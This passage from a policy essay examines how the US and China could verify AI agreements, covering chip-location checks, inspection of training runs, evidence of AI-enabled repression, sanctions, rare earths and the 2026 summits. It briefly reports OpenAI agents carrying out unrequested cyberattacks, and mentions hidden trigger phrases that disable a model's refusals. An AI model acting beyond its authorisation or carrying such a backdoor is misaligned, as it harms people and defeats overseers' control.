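Checks on *chip location* have improved most recently. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a check that uses the secret key built into each advanced chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip uses its key to prove its identity in the reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would need about 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

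Researchers have tried a simple version of the check on H100s, and Nvidia is developing one that it reportedly plans to introduce on its newer Blackwell chips. The servers the check relies on would cost no more than about $12.5 million a year. The check doesn't work until someone installs the chip, so smugglers could divert it in transit. An attacker who took over one of the servers could also falsify the delays.

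Site visits are more reliable, but inspectors can still be deceived. In the Supermicro smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number labels while the real ones were in China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest also asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within a day or two.

These methods are better suited to an exporter checking its customers than to two rivals checking each other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had such features. China would presumably let its chips report their location only to its own servers or to ones under joint control.

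Checking *training runs* requires access to what happens inside the data centre. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, monitors would first work out whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. Power use and network traffic offer clues, since chips training a large model together exchange data constantly. The developer could also save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would then rerun a random stretch of the training to check that one copy led to the next.

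The inspected company will not do the rerun on a rival's computer, because that would mean handing over its model, and the rival will not trust a computer that the company controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both countries have checked, which could process secret information and release only the result. It would work with simple monitoring devices installed in ordinary data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the same problem with a way to record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust.

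*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that checks on AI in data centres could be ready within a few years, with serious effort. It concludes that the prospects are much worse for checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments would resist detailed inspection.

In November 2026 twelve American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint paper on these problems. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) recommends turning broad goals into concrete claims that an outsider can check. An outsider could not check a promise to develop AI responsibly, but might be able to check a statement that a particular data centre trained no model above a certain size last month. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight (such as inspections), proof (such as cryptographic proofs) and infrastructure (such as monitoring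 devices in data centres). It says that the methods vary in maturity and that the two countries need research both can trust.

Officials have shown some interest too. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the Chinese and US governments agreed in September to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and scheduled talks on AI for November. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to use such talks to prepare verification measures.

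Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that better tools may not make agreement more likely. Even a record of when chips are busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the record and analyse it later with better AI. Fear of such spying makes governments share less, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement then demand stricter checks, which increase that fear.

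Daley gives the example of the failed 1963 negotiation over a complete nuclear test ban, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Daley proposes designing each check so that the inspected state can see exactly what information leaves the site. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a determined government.

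### Hospital records and loyalty scores

A hospital system might rent part of a data centre to run a language model that reads patients' notes and flags people at risk of a heart attack. The police might rent the next row of servers and use the same model to read private messages and flag people at risk of disloyalty. Both uses turn text into a short label. The chips perform the same multiplications, and the electricity use and network traffic could be almost identical. An inspector would have to see the instructions or the text to tell the two apart, which means reading either medical records or police files.

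Lawfare describes a possible way around this. Some cryptographic techniques let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is genuine without showing the data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues similarly for records that show which model ran and what it did but reveal nothing about its weights or data. In principle, an agreed program could examine every instruction given to a model and report only whether any broke the rules.

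But the police could divide the work into harmless steps. One model would transcribe calls, another would summarise them, and an ordinary database would add up the scores. The parties would also need to agree on what counts as repression, which often depends on how the output is used. A list of people who discussed explosives could lead to the arrest of a bomber or of a miner who criticised the government.

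Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests a deeper reason why governments would refuse inspection. They expect it to be most dangerous at sites involved in the regime's own security, which are the sites inspectors would need to see in this case. A sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the secrets around it, but a police database of suspected opponents is itself the secret. It would show which generals the ruler distrusts and who informs on them, which a foreign intelligence service would need to know to organise a coup. Even a government that had obeyed the ban would have good reason to keep inspectors out, so its refusal would be very weak evidence of a violation.

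For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about behaviour whose effects outsiders can observe. Some rules about behaviour don't meet this standard, such as the agreement between Trump and Xi in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish an officer who weighs a decision from one who approves whatever the computer suggests. Mass arrests are easier to observe, although usually only after the harm is done.

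### Evidence that needs no consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need a suspected state's permission from those that need little or none, such as satellite imaging. Most of what outsiders know about AI repression comes from material that no government agreed to provide for that purpose.

Procurement notices show what officials want to buy. In July 2021 the government of Henan province published a tender for a system that would use 3,000 facial-recognition cameras to track journalists, foreign students and others. It would sort journalists into red, yellow and green categories by how much they concerned officials. The research company IPVM found the document, and Reuters reported in November that the technology company Neusoft had won the contract. Reuters could not establish whether the system was running. Governments can also stop publishing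 such notices if they find them embarrassing.

*Leaked files* can reveal how a system works and who has bought it. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on an unsecured database of about 133,000 examples of Chinese text, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers, collected to help a language model find politically sensitive posts. The data did not identify who had built the system. Later that year a leak of more than 100,000 documents from Geedge Networks, the company whose equipment Myanmar's army uses, showed that it had also supplied censorship technology to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Pakistan. Such evidence would help enforce a transfer control, but an agreement can't rely on leaks because they are unpredictable.

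Refugees' testimony describes what happened to people after a surveillance system flagged them. For a 2018 report, Human Rights Watch interviewed 58 former residents of Xinjiang, including five former detainees. They described indoctrination and abuse in the camps, and officials who came to stay in families' homes. Refugees seldom know what software the police used, so their evidence is strongest when combined with documents or technical analysis.

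People who build the systems can supply the missing detail. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC that he had equipped police stations in Xinjiang with cameras meant to detect emotions, and that the authorities had tested the cameras on Uyghurs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) recommends whistleblower programmes as an additional check on AI agreements. These programmes will help people less in countries where they are imprisoned for speaking out.

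*Company disclosures* are sometimes accidental. In 2020 IPVM found a report on Huawei's website about a 2018 test of facial-recognition software from Megvii. The functions the software had passed included a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in the real world.

Other companies publish what they find. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that monitored social media. The users claimed the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. OpenAI could not verify that, partly because the tool seemed to run on another company's published model. Companies also choose what to disclose, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

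Together these sources can establish a pattern of repression without the risks of inspection. The case they supported about Xinjiang was strong, where the authorities needed builders, suppliers, guards and extensive paperwork. They are much less useful for proving that a government has stopped doing something, and an agreement would require that proof. If AI allows a government to repress people with fewer employees and fewer arrests, there will also be fewer witnesses and less visible evidence.

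### AI that refuses forbidden orders

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents that obey orders unless doing so would break a particular treaty. The paper focuses on new treaties about AI but suggests that the idea could extend to human rights treaties. A police agent might then search for a kidnapper but refuse to rank citizens by loyalty. The approach is appealing because a government could keep its orders secret. Its rival would need to know only what the AI would refuse to do.

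Convincing the rival of this would be difficult. Testers could give the model thousands of forbidden orders and still miss a secret phrase that turned its refusals off. Even if the model had no such phrase, the government could replace it the day after the test. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal the swap, but inspectors would still have to check the fingerprint on the computers that the police actually use.

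The rival would also need to know that the police had no other model, such as a published one they had trained further to refuse less. Dividing the work into harmless steps would also defeat a treaty-following agent, since a request to summarise a single conversation may not show what the summary is for.

Governments may not want such agents in any case. The Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits on Claude, so it is unlikely to welcome limits designed to reassure an enemy.

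The idea is more practical when the company supplying the model keeps it. A company that runs an AI system in its own data centre and rents a foreign government access to it can build in the refusals and confirm which version is running. But the government would have to trust the company with its data, and a state with good models of its own would have little reason to accept those terms.

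## What could make rival states comply?

Arms agreements between rivals last mainly because each side can answer cheating in kind. A ban on repression lacks this protection, because a government cannot punish another for spying on its citizens by spying on its own. Other states would have to link compliance to something else, such as by threatening China's trade or offering it chips. The United States could hurt China badly by restricting trade, but China can retaliate by withholding rare earths. The AI agreements the two governments announced in 2026 do not deal with repression.

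### An arms race that can stop itself

Suppose two states promise not to build a weapon, and each decides every year whether to keep its promise. The numbers below show what a year is worth to state A.

| | B keeps the promise | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 3 | 0 |
| A cheats | 5 | 1 |

In any single year, A does better by cheating, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both complied.

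They can do better if they expect to meet again. Suppose each state keeps its promise until the other cheats, and from then on builds the weapon every year. A state that cheats gains 2 in the first year, because it gets 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, it will keep its promise when:

*2 ≤ 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2d / (1 − d)*

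This is true whenever *d* is at least one half, meaning that each government gives next year at least half the weight it gives this year. The agreement can then survive without a court or a police force.

Compliance is harder to sustain when detection is slow or the prize for cheating is bigger. If B needs two years to notice, A collects 5 twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.71. If being the only cheater were worth 20 instead of 5, *d* would have to be about 0.9. People who expect a lead in AI to be decisive therefore have reason to doubt that a mutual slowdown would last, even with good inspectors.

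### Why repression is different

If China broke a promise not to run an AI system that reads every citizen's messages, the United States could not usefully respond in kind, as it might with a weapon, because running such a system on Americans would harm them without hurting the Chinese government. The United States would also have a weaker reason to respond at all, since it loses little from the violation itself, whereas a secret weapon would threaten it directly.

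The punishment therefore has to come from elsewhere. Suppose repression is worth 10 to a regime, and other states detect and punish it 30 percent of the time. The regime expects to lose 0.3 times the penalty, so to deter repression the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33. That is more than three times the benefit, because the regime will usually escape punishment.

The regime also has to believe that complying would spare it the penalty. If it thinks it has a 20 percent chance of suffering the same penalty even if it complies, perhaps because its rival wants to weaken it, then complying reduces the risk by only 10 percentage points, from 30 percent to 20 percent.

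| Chance of punishment for repression | Penalty needed if complying is safe | Penalty needed if complying still carries a 20 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 11 | 14 |
| 50 percent | 20 | 33 |
| 30 percent | 33 | 100 |

These numbers are invented, but they help show where a policy would fail. The 30 percent combines the chance that outsiders discover the repression with the chance that they then act. If they discover it three times in four and act on 40 percent of what they discover, the regime faces punishment 30 percent of the time. The evidence on Xinjiang was strong and the UN Human Rights Council still voted against a debate, so the bigger problem there was unwillingness to act, which better detection would not have fixed.

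A value of 10 is probably far too low for the surveillance that keeps a regime in power. If rulers value staying in power at 1,000 and think surveillance lowers their risk of losing it by 5 percentage points, surveillance is worth 50 to them, and the penalty would have to exceed 167. Selling surveillance systems to a foreign army such as Myanmar's is presumably worth much less to Beijing. If those sales were worth 1, and other states detected and punished them half the time, a penalty of just over 2 would be enough. Outsiders should therefore start with exports and leave dismantling China's own system for later.

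Reciprocity works for AI that a state uses against people in other countries, such as for spreading propaganda to foreign voters or hacking exiles' phones. Either side can do these things to the other, so each can offer to stop if the other does.

### Sanctions and tariffs

The United States has tried linking China's trade to human rights. In May 1993 President Clinton ordered that China would keep its *most-favoured-nation* status, the low tariffs that most countries enjoyed, only if it made "overall, significant progress" on human rights within a year. Chinese police detained dissidents around the time the American secretary of state visited Beijing the following March. In May 1994 Clinton conceded that China had not made enough progress, but renewed its status and dropped the condition. He pointed out that exports to China earned more than $8 billion a year and supported 150,000 American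 jobs.

The penalty would have hurt China a great deal, but the threat failed because Chinese leaders correctly judged that Clinton would not carry it out. China's economy is now many times larger, and a similar threat would be harder to believe.

Sanctions have a mixed record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of 204 cases at least partly successful. Robert Pape reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five, mostly because he thought military force or other causes explained the rest. Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) adds a reason for pessimism about China. Governments impose sanctions most readily on their adversaries, but adversaries concede least, because they expect more disputes and fear that conceding now will weaken them later.

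China also retaliates against sanctions. In March 2021 the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States sanctioned a handful of officials over Xinjiang, and Beijing responded the same day with sanctions on European politicians and researchers. The European Parliament then froze an investment agreement that the EU and China had spent seven years negotiating, which hurt both sides, while the police in Xinjiang carried on as before.

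Tariffs are a stronger form of pressure, but they can be evaded. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes how supply chains adapted to the American tariffs by rerouting goods. Closing those routes would take cooperation from allies, and CSIS's *From Tariffs to Tech Power* reports that Japan and Europe were wary of joining a common front against China while Washington kept its tariffs on their cars.

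### China's hold on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things. The magnets go into car motors, missiles and chip-making machines. China Focus puts China's share of the world's supply at roughly 70 percent, and its share of refining is closer to 90 percent.

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs sharply, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it ran out of magnets. The two countries had set tariffs so high that most trade between them would have stopped, but in May they backed down. Seed Daily reported that the United States would cut its rate from 145 percent to 30 percent and China from 125 percent to 10 percent. *Why the US and China pulled back from the edge* (Guida, Desrochers and colleagues, 2025) interprets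 the retreat as an admission that complete economic separation would be too painful for both.

China then used the metals to get concessions on technology.

| 2025 | What China did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | Agreed to speed up rare-earth licences | Lifted new limits on chip-design software and allowed H20 sales again |
| October and November | Announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year | Suspended its rule on companies half owned by blacklisted ones, and cut tariffs by 10 percentage points |

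Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for that decision, so rare earths may not have been decisive. China's October controls copied the American foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made in Taiwan. They would have required a licence even for some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up only 0.1 percent of the value.

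The pressure continued into 2026. Getting China to ease its restrictions on critical minerals was still an American priority after the leaders' summit in May, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House was still working in September to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

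This changes what the United States can credibly threaten. Suppose a trade penalty would cost China 40 units and, after China retaliated, cost the United States 25. An American president might accept that loss to stop a weapon that could do 50 units of damage to the United States. To accept it to protect people in Xinjiang, the president would have to value their freedom at more than 25 units. Clinton did not value human rights in China highly enough to risk $8 billion in exports.

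China's advantage in rare earths should shrink over time, because buyers who cannot rely on Chinese magnets pay for mines and factories elsewhere, just as chip controls push Chinese buyers toward Huawei. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries take years to build, and supporters of chip controls think the next few years matter most.

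### What chips can buy

Access to chips looks like the obvious reward because it is valuable and relevant to AI, and a supplier can stop delivering if the buyer breaks its promise. But the United States has already exchanged much of this access for other things. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips in return for licences to sell them to China. RANE (2025), a risk-analysis company, warned that putting trade ahead of technology would encourage Beijing to ask for looser controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to license the much stronger H200. Neither decision set any condition concerning the Chinese police other than a ban on selling them the chips.

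Beijing has also made chip sales a weaker incentive by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that China's internet regulator was already doing this by autumn 2025. Beijing will not make political concessions for chips it discourages its own companies from buying. It would probably concede more for chip-making tools, which it cannot yet replace, but exporters least want to sell those, because the buyer keeps the factory after the agreement ends.

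Membership of a democratic coalition is a weaker inducement for China, because China would have to stop being one of the coalition's targets before it could join. It is better suited to countries that want chips and have less at stake in surveillance. If a small government valued watching its critics at 10 and membership at 50, a 30 percent chance of expulsion would deter it, because the expected loss of 15 would exceed the gain of 10. For this to work, the coalition would have to be willing to expel members, and the government would have to believe that members in good standing kept their chips.

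### What China says it wants

China's official texts on AI accept some international rules but center on sovereignty. Xi Jinping presented the main one, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. It calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines", exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains.

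The rule against manipulation is a fairly strong rule on conduct, but it protects only people in other countries. The initiative also calls for protecting personal data against illegal collection, but each state can make its own collection legal. A treaty that followed the text closely could forbid China from targeting American voters with AI propaganda, but it would not restrict the police platform in Xinjiang, and it would treat the American chip controls as a violation.

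China has been building institutions to promote this view. In 2024 it set up a group of countries at the United Nations to help poorer ones develop AI. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that July Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Many governments that want cheap AI without criticism of how they govern will find this more attractive than Amodei's coalition.

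### Amodei's slowdown and Beijing's reply

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. By *pacing* he means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without stopping the training of new ones. He proposed three steps:

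1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei repeated his call to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making tools. He also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on foreign data centres that rent to Chinese customers. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically.

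According to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's call as "fearmongering" and urged countries to cooperate and to avoid confrontation and cutthroat competition. The state-run newspaper Global Times gives the fullest version of the Chinese objection in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that publish their models.

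Some people outside China made a similar complaint. In a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute Beijing's reaction more to rivalry than to a settled opinion about safety. They expect its position to soften if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

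### Can a state contain a rival and bargain with it?

A government can negotiate with a rival while restricting its access to technology, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Supporters of controls can also argue that the controls create bargaining power, because a government that wants them lifted has a reason to offer something in return. In May 2026 a writer in Townhall blamed the failure of the first American and Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, on a lack of leverage, and argued that there was now some. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, thinks a deal on the pace of AI development requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust.

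A control gives a state bargaining power only if the state is willing to lift it. Amodei wants the controls to keep China behind during the years that he thinks will settle the balance of power, so China could agree to everything he asked and still not get the chips. Rhodium Group describes a related view among supporters of strict controls, who hold that the United States can safely slow down only if China slows in parallel. On that view, the controls make American restraint safe, so Washington could not trade them for a promise. Xiang's complaint is fair against this version of the policy because, in the terms of the earlier table, China would face a high chance of punishment even if it complied.

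In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

Suppose China values continuing the race at 4 and a slowdown that freezes it in second place at 3. It will refuse the slowdown. If Washington threatens throttling that would reduce the value of racing to 2, the slowdown becomes the better choice. Washington could also improve the offer, for instance by letting China catch up to an equal limit on compute, which might be worth 5 to China. Combining a milder threat with a better offer would probably be safest, since a government that gives in to a threat alone will look for a way out as soon as the threat weakens.

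The credibility of a threat from Washington depends heavily on what it would restrict. Broad trade restrictions would resemble the tariffs of spring 2025, which both governments abandoned within weeks, and China would retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Tighter limits on chips and rented compute would cost Americans less, so the threat would be more credible. However, the United States imposed one of the strongest of these limits, the rule on remote access, on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi. Washington can now offer to relax the rule, but it can threaten to impose it only on data centres still within their grace period.

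A mutual slowdown would be much easier to enforce than a ban on repression, because each side could speed up again if the other cheated. The threat of throttling would therefore be needed mainly to get the agreement signed, whereas a clause on domestic surveillance would need outside penalties for as long as it lasted. The clause would also make the whole deal harder to reach, because China's leaders value domestic surveillance far more than American leaders value any surveillance they would give up in return. Negotiators who mainly feared losing control of AI would have good reason to leave the clause out.

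### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. The seventh item sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted by The Korea Times, uses almost the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence". Both lists also cover tariffs and Iran's nuclear programme, but none of the eight Chinese items and none of the American passages on AI concern surveillance, repression or human rights.

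CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel is easy to agree on because each side gives up almost nothing and both would want a warning if the other lost control of an AI system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this "very important". Xinhua's account, relayed by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is vaguer. In it, Xi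 asks both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but the military pledge does not appear. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their official accounts. The newer pledge covers much more but rests so far on one American official's description. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's report mentions surveillance or repression.

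At the same meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reports. Leicht and Singer had noted in September that he was not interested in pacing either. The United States has the most power to link chips or trade to a norm against repression, but its government does not currently want new global rules on AI. Other governments would have to start the norm, or it would have to wait for another US president.

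Trump has other uses for his bargaining power. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump said in Shenzhen he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". The two leaders expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the issues left for that meeting are tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which Ng reports will expire on 10 January 2027.
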